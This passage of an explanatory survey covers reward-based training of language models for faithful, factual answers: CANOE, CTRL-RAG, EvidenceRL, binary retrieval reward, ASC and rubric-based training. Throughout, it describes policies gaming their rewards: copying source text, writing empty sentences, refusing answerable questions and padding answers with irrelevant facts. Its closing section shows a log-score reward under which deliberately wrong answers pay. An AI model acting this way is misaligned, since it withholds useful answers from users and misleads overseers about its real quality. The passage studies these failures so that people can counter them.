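at the end of the summary, minus a KL penalty with weight α on each token. The logarithm makes a clear failure expensive: log e is −0.05 when e is 95% and −2.3 when e is 10%. Roit and colleagues trained one version with α = 0.1 and a more tightly restrained one with α = 0.2. As a comparison, they also trained a model by ordinary imitation on only those example summaries that the checker accepted.

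| Model | Checker accepts | Raters find fully supported | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of all examples | 63.9% | 27.3% | 21.7 |
| Imitation of accepted examples | 74.5% | 31.3% | 20.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.2 | 83.2% | 39.0% | 20.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.1 | 94.7% | 56.6% | 17.7 |

Three raters judged each summary of 100 articles and had to answer "no" for any slight deviation. The checker accepted far more summaries than they did. But with α = 0.1, both acceptance rates rose by about 30 points, so most of the improvement seems to have been real, although the raters still rejected more than four in ten of these summaries. They also judged more of them to be concise and to cover what mattered.

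Much of the improvement came from making summaries less specific. Roit and colleagues examined 60 summaries from the α = 0.2 run whose verdict changed during training, nearly always from rejected to accepted. In 27 the policy had dropped a detail, and in 13 it had replaced one with something broader, such as changing "landed in Florida" to "returned to Earth" in a summary about astronauts. That change is an improvement if the article doesn't mention Florida, but otherwise it loses information. A much smaller policy, with 220 million parameters, cut too much, producing summaries half the usual length.

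The remaining errors were mostly small additions, such as names, places and job titles. One summary called Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador, although the article never gave his job. Roit and colleagues report that the job title was correct and that the checker accepted most additions of this kind, perhaps because it had learned the same facts in training. Rewards from a checker that relies on such facts can't train a policy to stop adding them.

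Roit and colleagues also compared their method with another group's earlier model, which was trained on human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. The checker accepted 94.6% of that model's summaries, 94.1% of those from plain imitation and 99.4% of those from entailment training. The entailment-trained model had an advantage because it was trained on this checker's verdicts, but it also scored highest on a separate measure based on generated questions. Training on human preferences had produced much longer summaries, which the source posts supported only slightly more often than those from plain imitation.

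### Rewards that need no checker

Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness via Synthetic Tasks*, did without a checker by creating 10,000 passage-based questions with known answers. Their method, CANOE, starts from facts in Wikidata, a public database, each stating a relation between two things. GPT-4o writes a passage and a question around the fact, and the second thing is the answer. Some questions require several steps of reasoning, and some come with a mixture of passages about different facts. In others the passage contradicts common knowledge, so a policy that answers from memory gets them wrong.

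The policy writes out its reasoning, then a long answer in full sentences, then a short answer of a few words. A program gives 1 point if the short answer exactly matches the correct answer and 1 point if the output has the right format. To score the long answer, the program replaces the original passage with it and asks the model the question again. The long answer earns 1 point if the model now gets the short answer right.

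In early trials, Si and colleagues rewarded only the short answers. The policy began copying pieces of the passage and lost its ability to write long answers. Other models they trained on short answers had a similar weakness. Before training, Llama-3-8B answered 49.2% of the questions exactly right in ConFiQA, a test with counterfactual passages. That rose to 65.1% after supervised training and 66.3% after a preference-based method. On FaithEval, a multiple-choice test of the same general skill, its score fell from 52.0% to 43.0% after supervised training and to 37.5% after the preference-based method.

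With all three rewards, Si and colleagues report that Llama-3-8B's overall score across 11 tasks rose by 22.6%. They say this put their models ahead of GPT-4o and o1, two leading systems of 2024. Those comparisons are less impressive than they sound, because large models did badly at this kind of task. GPT-4o got only 31.5% of the ConFiQA questions exactly right, fewer than Llama did before this training, presumably because GPT-4o had more knowledge to fall back on.

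The reward for long answers depends only on whether they contain the key fact, though, so it doesn't penalize invented details. One of the paper's examples asks where Super Mario comes from. A long answer that says Japan and adds an invented release date would still lead the model to "Japan" and earn its point.

Tan, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *CTRL-RAG*, take the reward from the policy's own probabilities. They start with questions whose supporting documents annotators have already marked. After the policy writes an answer, software computes how probable that answer is with all the documents in the prompt, and again with one supporting document removed. It repeats this for each supporting document and keeps the one whose removal hurts most. The evidential contribution is

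E = log P(answer | all documents) − log P(answer | all but that document),

and the reward is E/√T, where T is the answer's length in tokens, or zero if E is below a threshold. Without the division by √T, the policy filled its answers with repetition until it reached the length limit.

Is this a reward for grounding or for confidence? Invented probabilities for the drug example help to answer that:

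| Claim | Probability without the report | With the report | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure fell by 4 mmHg. | 1% | 90% | 4.50 |
| The drug prevents strokes. | 20% | 60% | 1.10 |
| The drug prevents strokes, after further training | 20% | 90% | 1.50 |
| A fact that the report states and the model already knew | 95% | 97% | 0.02 |

The report supports the first and last claims but not the one about strokes. Its discussion of blood pressure still makes the stroke claim more probable under the model, so that claim receives a higher reward than the supported fact the model already considered probable. The reward rises further if the policy becomes more confident in the stroke claim. This reward measures how much the document influenced the answer, which resembles faithfulness in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense of a true account of where an answer came from. Influence often accompanies support,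 but a document can also influence an answer that misstates it.

During training, the probability of the answers given the documents rose and then leveled off, while their probability without the supporting document kept falling. This suggests the later gains came from greater dependence on the documents rather than growing confidence. However, Tan and colleagues trained without a KL penalty because it opposed the probability changes their reward encouraged, so nothing kept the policy near its starting point.

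They also recognized that an answer could be "faithfully wrong" if its document was wrong, and tried multiplying the rescaled reward by 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. The table gives accuracy for two open models that reason before answering. The PRGB benchmark replaces real facts with placeholders so that models can't answer from memory.

| Reward | Qwen3-8B, average | Qwen3-8B, PRGB | Qwen3-30B, average | Qwen3-30B, PRGB |
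|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised training only) | 81.6% | 84.7% | 80.3% | 84.5% |
| Correct answer | 83.6% | 86.7% | 83.1% | 85.9% |
| Evidential contribution | 83.8% | 88.1% | 85.0% | 89.5% |
| Both, multiplied | 85.0% | 89.4% | 84.9% | 88.9% |

Tan and colleagues describe an advantage of over three points on PRGB in every comparison, but the gain over the reward for correct answers is 1.4 points for the smaller model and 3.6 for the larger. When the models answered without reasoning, the gains were zero and 2.0 points. These are modest but fairly consistent gains in finding the right answer among distracting documents. The scores don't measure how many unsupported claims surrounded the right answer, or whether the models' confidence was justified.

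### Scoring grounding and correctness together

*EvidenceRL* (Tamo, Lu and colleagues, 2026) returned to an entailment checker and added a reward for correct answers. Its policies named the heart conditions of intensive-care patients and gave reasons for each diagnosis. Because a patient's file is too long to check in one piece, the software combines the main complaint and history with one other section at a time, such as the physical exam or a scan. For each combination, the checker estimates the probability that the text entails the reasoning and the probability that it contradicts the reasoning, and the software subtracts the second from the first. The grounding score g is whichever of these differences is furthest from zero, so a strong match in one section can hide a slightly weaker contradiction in another.

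The reward adds 1 for valid format, up to 1 for correct diagnoses, and up to 2 for grounding:

reward = format + correctness + 2 × (g + 1)/2.

With these weights, a wrong diagnosis with perfect grounding gets 1 + 0 + 2 = 3, the same as a correct diagnosis that the file neither supports nor contradicts (1 + 1 + 1 = 3). A cardiologist might not consider the two equally good.

Tamo and colleagues tested what the grounding term adds by training three models with and without it. Correctness below is an F1 score for the top three diagnoses, and grounding is the checker's average score across the sections, times 100.

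| Model | Before: correctness, grounding | Correctness reward only | With grounding reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 37.0, 45.3 | 57.5, 56.4 | 54.5, 77.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 44.2, 34.3 | 49.7, 39.4 | 46.8, 54.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 46.5, 21.5 | 54.2, 25.8 | 49.3, 38.0 |

Rewarding correct diagnoses improved grounding a little by itself. The grounding reward added 12 to 21 points to the grounding score but lowered correctness by 3 to 5 points. The checker that supplied the reward also produced all the grounding scores, so Tamo and colleagues re-evaluated five models with a different checker.

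| Change after training, in percentage points | Training checker | Independent checker |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses both correct and supported | +5.3 to +29.8 | +1.0 to +16.0 |
| Diagnoses both wrong and contradicted | −1.5 to −13.4 | −0.3 to −1.8 |

The direction is the same in every case, but the gains are much smaller. Tamo and colleagues attribute this to the second checker's lack of medical training. The policies may also have partly learned to produce what the first checker tends to score highly. Only a doctor reading the files could tell how much each explanation contributes.

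EvidenceRL also didn't always raise the grounding score the most. Gemma-3-4B scored 68.9 with a simpler method, DPO on pairs of well-grounded and badly grounded answers with no reward for correctness, and 54.0 with EvidenceRL. Its correctness was almost the same with both methods. Some of the answers in the pairs came from other models, so Gemma may have been learning from better examples. Llama-3.2-3B did better with EvidenceRL on both grounding and correctness.

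Results on bar exam questions were similar. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share of correct answers that the training checker rated as well supported rose from 32.8% to 67.6%. Accuracy rose from 57.3% to 60.7%, an increase well within the margin of error on a small test.

### Paying only for answers without errors

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) used the all-or-nothing rule, but their checker looks for contradictions instead of support. The policy answers without documents. Before training, the researchers found up to ten web pages for each question, using its reference answer. During training, software picks the passages most relevant to the policy's answer, and Qwen3-32B, a larger model, compares them with the whole answer in one pass. The reward is 1 if the checker finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise, so "I don't know" earns 1. They call this binary retrieval-augmented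 reward.

The table compares it with other ways of training Qwen3-8B. The error rate is the share of claims that retrieved evidence doesn't support in long answers, and the share of questions answered wrongly in short ones. AlpacaEval tests general quality, as judged by a language model.

| Training | Errors, long answers | Errors, short answers | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
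| DPO on more and less factual answers | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 |
| Reward for general quality | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 |
| Reward for share of supported claims | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| Binary reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

The version presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, also titled *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, reports cuts of 39.3% in long-form hallucination and 54.4% in short-form hallucination. Many of the wrong short answers became "I don't know". Rewarding general quality made the long answers less accurate than before, as the work on human raters suggests it would.

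The 2026 version also states that, in theory, the method makes answers with errors less likely but preserves the distribution of the error-free ones. This follows from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β). Every error-free answer has r = 1 and gets the same factor, so their relative odds don't change. Suppose the starting model writes error-free answers A and B 20% and 10% of the time, and an answer with a mistake the other 70%. With β = 0.5, the factor for error-free answers is 7.4, and the shares become 51%, 25% and 24%. A is still twice as likely as B, so the model keeps any preference, such as for style or detail, that made A more likely.

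A reward for the share of correct claims would also give every error-free answer the same score if the checker were perfect. In practice, the search fails to find evidence for some true claims. An error-free answer that includes them gets a lower reward, so the policy shifts toward claims that are easy to confirm. The contradiction rule does not lower the reward when evidence is missing.

The guarantee has limits. Chen and colleagues used β = 0.001 for Qwen3-8B, which would make the factor e^1000 and eliminate every answer in which the checker finds an error. The trained model still made plenty of errors, so training probably stopped well short of the formula's optimum. The overall mix of answers can also change even if the odds among error-free answers don't. For example, a model might give detailed answers 80% of the time and short ones 20% of the time. If 10% of the detailed answers and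 80% of the short ones are free of errors, removing every answer with an error leaves only a third of the answers detailed. Something like this may have happened to Qwen3-8B's biographies, which went from an average of 30.0 claims to 13.6, although the number of correct claims barely changed (8.8 and 8.6).

The contradiction rule also rewards unsupported claims, as long as nothing contradicts them. If the checker had only the trial report, the flat yes would earn 1. An invented detail about an obscure person is even less likely to be penalized, since few web pages exist to contradict it. The test of long answers counted unsupported claims as errors, and their share still fell, so this loophole didn't ruin the results. But the researchers could find evidence for those questions, and the reward does little to discourage invention where evidence is thin.

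This reward also trains factuality, not faithfulness, because the checker compares the answer with evidence that the policy never received. In the drug example, the outside fact about blood pressure and strokes would earn the full reward even if the user had asked for an answer based only on the report. If the policy were given the mistaken newspaper story while the checker had the trial report, a faithful summary of the story would earn nothing.

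## How do models score well on faithfulness without becoming more faithful?

A policy can exploit a checker's mistakes, but it can also raise its faithfulness reward when every verdict is correct. Many of these rewards measure the share of sentences or claims that the source supports, and the policy chooses which sentences to write. It can replace a risky sentence with one copied from the source or one too empty to be wrong, or it can leave the sentence out.

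### Why copying raises the reward

*Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in models that write long answers from retrieved passages. It classifies a sentence as copied if at least half of its words fall in runs of five or more words that also appear in the passages, and as authored otherwise.

Suppose an answer has n sentences, of which n_c are copied and n_a are authored. The checker accepts a share s_c of the copied sentences and a share s_a of the authored ones. The reward is then

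R = (n_c · s_c + n_a · s_a) / n.

Writing ρ for the share of copied sentences, n_c/n, turns this into

R = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a).

If the model's own sentences have a score s_a of 0.80 and copied ones have a score s_c of 0.95, raising the copied share ρ from 0.3 to 0.7 lifts the reward from 0.845 to 0.905, although the model's own sentences are no more reliable than before. To get the same increase without more copying, the policy would have to raise s_a to about 0.89, which is much harder to learn.

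The gap between s_c and s_a is large in practice. The checker rejected 15.3% of authored sentences and 4.2% of copied ones when Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, answered questions from ASQA, a set of factual questions that call for long answers. The gap isn't just a quirk of the checker, because human annotators found errors in 12.2% of authored sentences and 1.9% of copied ones in another dataset, RAGTruth. Even before training, picking the highest-scoring of eight answers raised the share of copied words for every model and dataset that Pham and colleagues examined.

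The source supports nearly all copied sentences, so an answer made of them is usually faithful, and some developers train models to copy more so that they invent less. Copying is still an exploit because, as the formula shows, it can raise the reward without improving the sentences the model writes itself. The model still has to write its own when no passage answers the question directly. A copied sentence can also mislead by omission, as a cherry-picked quotation does.

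### Shorter, emptier answers and refusals

The table shows the results when Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B to raise the share of supported sentences. A sentence is vacuous if the checker accepts it with only the question as its source. For example, the checker might accept "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. The vacuous share is the fraction of supported authored sentences that are vacuous. Exact match is the share of ASQA's expected short answers that appear in the model's answer.

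| Training | Reward | Words copied | Length (words) | Vacuous | Refusals | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8 |
| GRPO with KL and copy penalties | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2 |
| DPO | 94.6 | 53.4% | 56 | 16.9% | 1.7% | 41.8 |

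With plain GRPO, the reward nearly reached its maximum while the answers shrank from 74 words to 14 and lost much of the information people had asked for. A checker not used in training accepted 96.1% of authored sentences, up from 82.5%, but the share of answers with no authored sentences rose from 15.4% to 81.0%.

Llama-3.1-8B scored well in a different way, by writing generic sentences. Its most frequent sentences became "A film was made." and "A song was released.", which received a reward of 99.8 but an exact match of 0.5. Its share of copied words fell from 45.5% to 4.6%, so a developer who checked only for copying would have seen an improvement and missed the collapse.

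A KL penalty kept Qwen3.5-9B's copying near its starting level but more than doubled its refusals. In the formula for the optimal policy under such a penalty, the probability of a refusal that the checker accepts rises by the same factor as that of a fully supported explanation, and a heavier penalty weakens both the exploit and the useful learning.

The copy penalty subtracts λ times the share of copied words from the reward, with λ set to the gap s_c − s_a. In the worked example, λ would be 0.15. If copied sentences are copied whole and all sentences are equally long, the reward becomes

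0.80 + 0.15ρ − 0.15ρ = 0.80,

so copying no longer pays. But a one-sentence answer saying that the passages don't contain the information copies nothing and earns 1 if the checker accepts it. The checker must have accepted most such answers, because the average reward was 92.0 while almost two-thirds of the answers were refusals.

Many of these refusals were wrong. Across all the models and datasets, a language model judged that the passages at least partly answered the question in 47.2% of the cases where copy-penalized policies declined to answer. The KL penalty alone produced similar mistakes. When asked how California taxes lottery winnings, a smaller Qwen model trained with the KL penalty replied that the passages did not contain the answer, even though one of them said that the state doesn't tax winnings from its own lottery.

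DPO also increased copying, though the increase was smaller when Pham and colleagues used only pairs of answers that copied about equally. Copying did not directly indicate which answer in those pairs was better, but training the model to prefer the better-supported one still made it copy more from the passages.

### Credit for sentences the model writes itself

GRPO assigns the whole answer's advantage to every sentence in it, so it can't easily favor grounded sentences (those supported by the passages and neither copied nor vacuous) over copied ones. Among the sentences whose probability it changed in samples from the untrained models, GRPO raised the probability of 75.5% of the grounded ones, 72.0% of the copied ones, and 58.8% of the vacuous ones.

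Pham and colleagues propose Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC), which scores each sentence separately. A sentence earns nothing if it is copied or vacuous, or if the checker gives it a probability p of 0.5 or less of being supported. Otherwise its credit is

1 − ln p / ln 0.5.

A sentence with p = 0.6 gets 0.26, one with p = 0.9 gets 0.85, and one with p = 1 gets 1. A flat score for everything above 0.5 would give a doubtful sentence the same score as a nearly certain one.

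The method then subtracts the average credit of all sentences in the group of sampled answers and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose a user asks, "Does the drug in this trial prevent strokes?" and the policy samples two answers of two sentences each.

| Answer | Sentence | Kind | GRPO advantage | ASC advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The report's own line about the 4 mmHg fall | Copied | +1 | −0.58 |
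| A | "The trial tested a drug." | Vacuous | +1 | −0.58 |
| B | "The trial can't settle this, because nobody measured strokes." | Grounded | −1 | +1.73 |
| B | "The drug will probably prevent some anyway." | Unsupported | −1 | −0.58 |

Both sentences of answer A are supported, so it gets a reward of 1, while answer B gets 0.5. GRPO therefore makes the only useful sentence in the table, which is in answer B, less likely. With ASC, that sentence is the only one that becomes more likely. More generally, a sentence without credit always has the lowest advantage in its group, and that advantage is negative whenever any other sentence earns credit.

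Pham and colleagues trained four models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and tested each on five datasets, three of them not used in training. The table gives Qwen3.5-9B's averages across the five. The sentence reward scores sentences one at a time, as ASC does, but credits any sentence the checker accepts, including copied and vacuous ones. All the trained versions used the same KL penalty.

| Training | Errors in authored sentences | Supported authored sentences per answer | Words copied | Refusals |
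|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 2.17 | 28.1% | 4.9% |
| Share of supported sentences | 3.9% | 2.03 | 27.2% | 23.3% |
| The same, with copy penalty | 0.9% | 1.22 | 6.2% | 79.7% |
| Sentence reward | 3.1% | 2.16 | 30.9% | 11.8% |
| ASC | 2.9% | 3.04 | 22.2% | 0.2% |

The policy with the lowest error rate declined to answer four out of five questions, so an error rate means little without a count of what the model still wrote. Over all 20 combinations of model and dataset, ASC reduced the error rate by a median of 38%. The other methods reduced it by 31% to 36%, and on each of the four models at least one of them had a lower average error rate than ASC. ASC's advantage is that it also increased the number of supported sentences the models wrote, by a median of 46%.

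The error rates come from Gemma-4-31B, a language model that took no part in training. Human annotators found a smaller improvement than Gemma did. For each of 250 questions from ELI5, two annotators compared one authored sentence from Llama-3.1-8B before training with one from after training, without knowing which was which. They judged 33.2% of the earlier sentences and 24.8% of the later ones unsupported, a drop of a quarter. The error rate measured by Gemma for the same model and dataset fell by 38%, from 27.9% to 17.4%. The annotators also compared 75 pairs of whole answers. They preferred ASC's answer in 22 pairs and the untrained model's in 12, and the rest were tied.

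Removing parts of the method from Qwen3.5-9B's training brought the old problems back:

- Without the copy test, the share of copied words rose to 33.3%, above the untrained model's 28.1%.
- Without the vacuity test, the vacuous share rose from 13.3% to 19.1%, and the error rate on a set of expert questions doubled from 3.7% to 7.5%.
- With one advantage for the whole answer, the model wrote slightly more supported sentences but made more errors on four of the five datasets.

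A policy could evade the copy test by changing a few words. Pham and colleagues found fewer such near-copies in the trained model's answers than in the untrained model's in 17 of the 20 combinations. However, they ran each competing method only once per model and didn't test models larger than 9 billion parameters.

The method's most serious flaw is that it discourages justified refusals. The untrained models declined 575 questions, and Gemma judged 85.4% of them unanswerable from the passages. Models trained with ASC answered most of the questions that the untrained models had been right to decline. When Gemma compared 181 of these answers with the original refusals, it usually rated the refusal higher, and ASC's win rate was only 32.3%, counting ties as half. A bare "the passages don't contain the answer" earns no credit if the checker finds it vacuous or unsupported. A statement such as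 "Nobody measured strokes" can earn credit if that fact is in the report, but many documents don't list what they omit.

None of the three tests checks whether a sentence answers the question. After ASC training, the smaller Qwen model answered the California question correctly, then added that jackpot winners can choose between a cash payout and yearly payments. The passage supported this, but the user had asked only about tax.

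### Correct but beside the point

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, found a more extreme version of this problem. In early experiments, a model asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" said that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work weren't readily available, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Their policy, Llama-3.1-8B, writes out its reasoning and then answers from memory. The checker splits the answer into claims and compares them with web search results, so this method trains factuality rather than faithfulness to supplied documents. In both cases, though, a model rewarded for supported claims can score well by adding correct facts that don't answer the question.

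Their reward for a correctly formatted answer with T claims, of which the search results support F, is

F/(T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · (1 if a judge prefers the answer, otherwise 0).

The first term rewards precision and the second rewards detail. For the third, the untrained model writes its own answer and judges whether it is better than the answer being scored. Answers in the wrong format get −1.

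Chen, Kulikov and colleagues added the 1 in the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, but it also discourages very short answers. An answer with one claim, which is correct, scores 0.50 for precision, while an answer with ten correct claims and no errors scores 0.91. Both would score 1 if precision were simply the share of claims that are correct, the measure Pham and colleagues studied.

The next table shows what each term contributed, averaged over six tests of long factual answers. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's.

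| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

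Rewarding precision alone raised precision by 24.7 points but lowered the answers' win rate, as judged by GPT-4o. Adding a reward for detail improved both precision and detail but lowered the win rate further, because the policy added correct, general statements that had little to do with the question. Rewarding relevance raised the win rate above 50% and lowered precision by less than two points.

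The last row shows how much the balance between the rewards depends on λ. With λ = 0.1, doubling the number of supported claims adds about 0.07 to the reward, not far below the 0.1 for winning the comparison. With λ = 0.01, it adds only 0.007.

A high win rate doesn't mean that an answer is accurate, though. In the same tests, GPT-4o preferred the answers of QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from early 2025, to those of the related but non-reasoning Qwen 2.5 32B 68.0% of the time. Yet the search results supported only 38.3% of QwQ's claims, compared with 51.4% of Qwen 2.5's. A judge like this can detect that an answer about Leon Wildes has turned into a lecture on immigration law, but it may miss an invented date. Combining its rating with a precision reward makes sense because each catches some problems that the other misses.

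The evaluation used different models from those in the training reward, so the policy is less likely to have merely learned what one judge model scores highly. But Chen, Kulikov and colleagues did not have people check the answers, because they considered that too expensive.

### When the list of requirements is incomplete

A rubric specifies what a good answer to each question should contain, but training on one may not solve the relevance problem. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) at Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers, distinguish failures where the judge misapplies the rubric from failures where the rubric leaves out something important.

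They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, with rewards from either GPT-4o-mini or a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 scored the same answers without influencing training. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% in both fields.

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria for which the policy had newly gained credit and calculated what share of these credits, weighted by value, all three panel members rejected. They call this share the exploitation rate.

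| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39% → 65% | 63% → 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of medical training with GPT-4o-mini, almost two-thirds of the newly earned credit was for things the answer didn't do, according to the whole panel. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, followed the same pattern. Scores on HealthBench, a separate medical test with rubrics written by physicians, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of their improvement by step 450. With GPT-OSS-120B, they stayed high until the end of training.

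The rate for GPT-OSS-120B is harder to interpret because the model matched human experts' judgements about as well as the individual panel members did. All four models had F1 scores of about 80 out of 100. Some of the credit that the panel rejected may therefore reflect reasonable disagreement.

The wrongly credited criteria fell into three groups of similar size. The most common mistake (36.0%) was giving credit when an answer met only part of a criterion. In the drug example, a criterion might require an answer to state that blood pressure fell and that nobody measured strokes, and a judge would make this mistake by giving credit for the blood pressure alone. Judges also treated something the reader could infer as if the answer had stated it (34.6%), such as accepting "120 patients" when a criterion requires the answer to say that the trial was small. The rest (29.4%) came from loose matching,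 such as accepting any remark about strokes when the rubric asks for a specific one. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to decide when to stop training without consulting a panel. They put the rubric into the policy's prompt, sampled answers, and measured how much less probable those answers became without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to write such answers unprompted. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, it stopped shrinking partway through training, close to the point where the panel's scores peaked, while the training reward kept rising.

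A better judge can't enforce a requirement that isn't in the rubric. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel's models chose the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but chose the untrained policy's answers on 78.4% when they judged without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

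In the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues analyzed, 90.2% of the weight went to what an answer should contain and only 8.6% to avoiding errors or unwanted material. Training raised the share of "contain" criteria that answers met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "avoid" criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Medical answers became almost three times as long. It is easy to list facts that an answer about a drug should mention, but impossible to list every false statement it might make.

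The 78.4% figure depends partly on how the judges were instructed. They had to count false claims and score a long answer with several mistakes below a shorter, accurate one. This is sensible for medicine, but it works against the long answers that rubric training produced. Nobody retrained the policy with a better-balanced rubric, so the link between the rubrics' imbalance and the drop in quality is only a correlation.

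Later work addresses different parts of the problem. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) give a judge known biases to observe when a policy starts to exploit them. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out random criteria at each training step, so the policy can rely less on exploiting any one criterion. However, this can't penalize an error that no criterion mentions. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to fix a rubric's defects before training starts.

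### What the exploits have in common

Each of these policies raised its reward by changing the content of its answers. When the reward is the share of sentences that are supported, shorter and safer answers score higher, because every additional sentence might be wrong. Longer answers score higher when the reward counts facts or rubric items, because an irrelevant or false addition lowers the score little or not at all. A policy could also raise the binary retrieval-augmented reward by saying less, since an answer that says little is unlikely to contain a contradiction.

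The table applies three of the rewards to possible answers about the drug and strokes. It assumes that the checker accepts every sentence, the refusal contains no factual claims, and the plain report makes three claims. The middle column uses the precision and detail terms from Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, with λ = 0.1 and no reward for relevance.

| Answer | Share supported | Precision and detail | Can earn ASC credit? |
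|---|---|---|---|
| The report's line about 4 mmHg, copied | 1 | 0.57 | No |
| "The trial tested a drug." | 1 | 0.57 | No |
| "The report doesn't contain the answer." | 1 | 0 | No |
| Ten facts about the patients' blood pressure, reworded | 1 | 1.15 | Yes |
| The plain report | 1 | 0.89 | Yes |

All five answers are faithful, so a reward for faithfulness alone does not favor the plain report over the other four. GopherCite's plausibility rating would probably rule out the copied line, the empty sentence and the ten facts, but a reply that sounds convincing can sway raters.

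## How can training reward stated doubt and declining to answer?

When Pham and colleagues penalized copying, their policies declined to answer far too often, because a refusal usually earned the maximum reward. Rewarding only correct answers has the opposite fault. A wrong answer and an abstention both earn 0, so the policy loses nothing by guessing. To strike a balance between excessive refusal and guessing, a developer has to decide how heavily to penalize wrong answers.

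### When answering pays

Suppose a right answer earns 1, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses λ. If the policy's answer has probability p of being right, attempting it earns

p − λ(1 − p)

on average, which is above zero only when p > λ/(1 + λ).

| Penalty λ | Answering pays when p is above | Average reward for answering at p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 3/4 | −0.6 |

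A developer can also use the formula to choose the penalty. To get answers only when the model's confidence is above a threshold t, the developer sets the penalty for a wrong answer at t/(1 − t), so a threshold of 90% needs a penalty of 9. Tan, Lin and colleagues credit this version to Adam Kalai and colleagues in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (2026).

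GopherCite's threshold could be changed after training, but here training builds the threshold into the policy. Users also can't tell from an answer alone whether the policy's confidence was 76% or 99%. If the answer includes that confidence, users can apply their own thresholds.

### Paying for an honest number

RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards) has the policy write an answer and then a confidence q between 0 and 1. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, set the reward at

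c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, which dates from a 1950 paper on checking weather forecasts. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one −q², so the average for an answer with probability p of being right is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)².

The policy earns its highest average reward, p², by stating q = p. Because p² grows with p, the policy earns the most when it also chooses the answer most likely to be right. The table shows the average rewards at p = 0.6.

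| Stated confidence | RLCR | Reward for right answers only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

Under the plain reward, the confidence a model states doesn't affect its reward. RLCR bases the reward for confidence on whether the answer was right, unlike Leng and colleagues' fixes to reward models.

Tan, Lin and colleagues show that rewards of this kind are equivalent to the rewards from many abstention quizzes added together. If the quizzes are all on the same answer, their thresholds t can be spread evenly from 0 to 1. In each quiz, a right answer earns 2(1 − t), a wrong one loses 2t, and declining earns nothing, so answering has a positive expected reward only if the chance p of being right is above t. Stating a confidence of 0.6 amounts to answering every quiz with a threshold below 0.6 and declining the rest. The average reward for stating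 q is then 1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right and −q² if it is wrong, which is RLCR's reward.

### Why a log score can reward deliberate mistakes

Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if stating honest probabilities gives the best expected score. The Brier score and the log score are both proper, but a developer can't safely swap one for the other. If q is the stated probability that an answer is right, the log score gives ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one.

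Suppose the policy gets 1 for a right answer plus the log score. At p = 0.6, an honest policy earns

0.6 + 0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4 ≈ −0.07.

If the model writes an answer it knows is wrong and states a confidence near 0, it gets a reward of about 0. Failing on purpose is therefore slightly better than an honest attempt, and it stays better until p reaches about 0.65.

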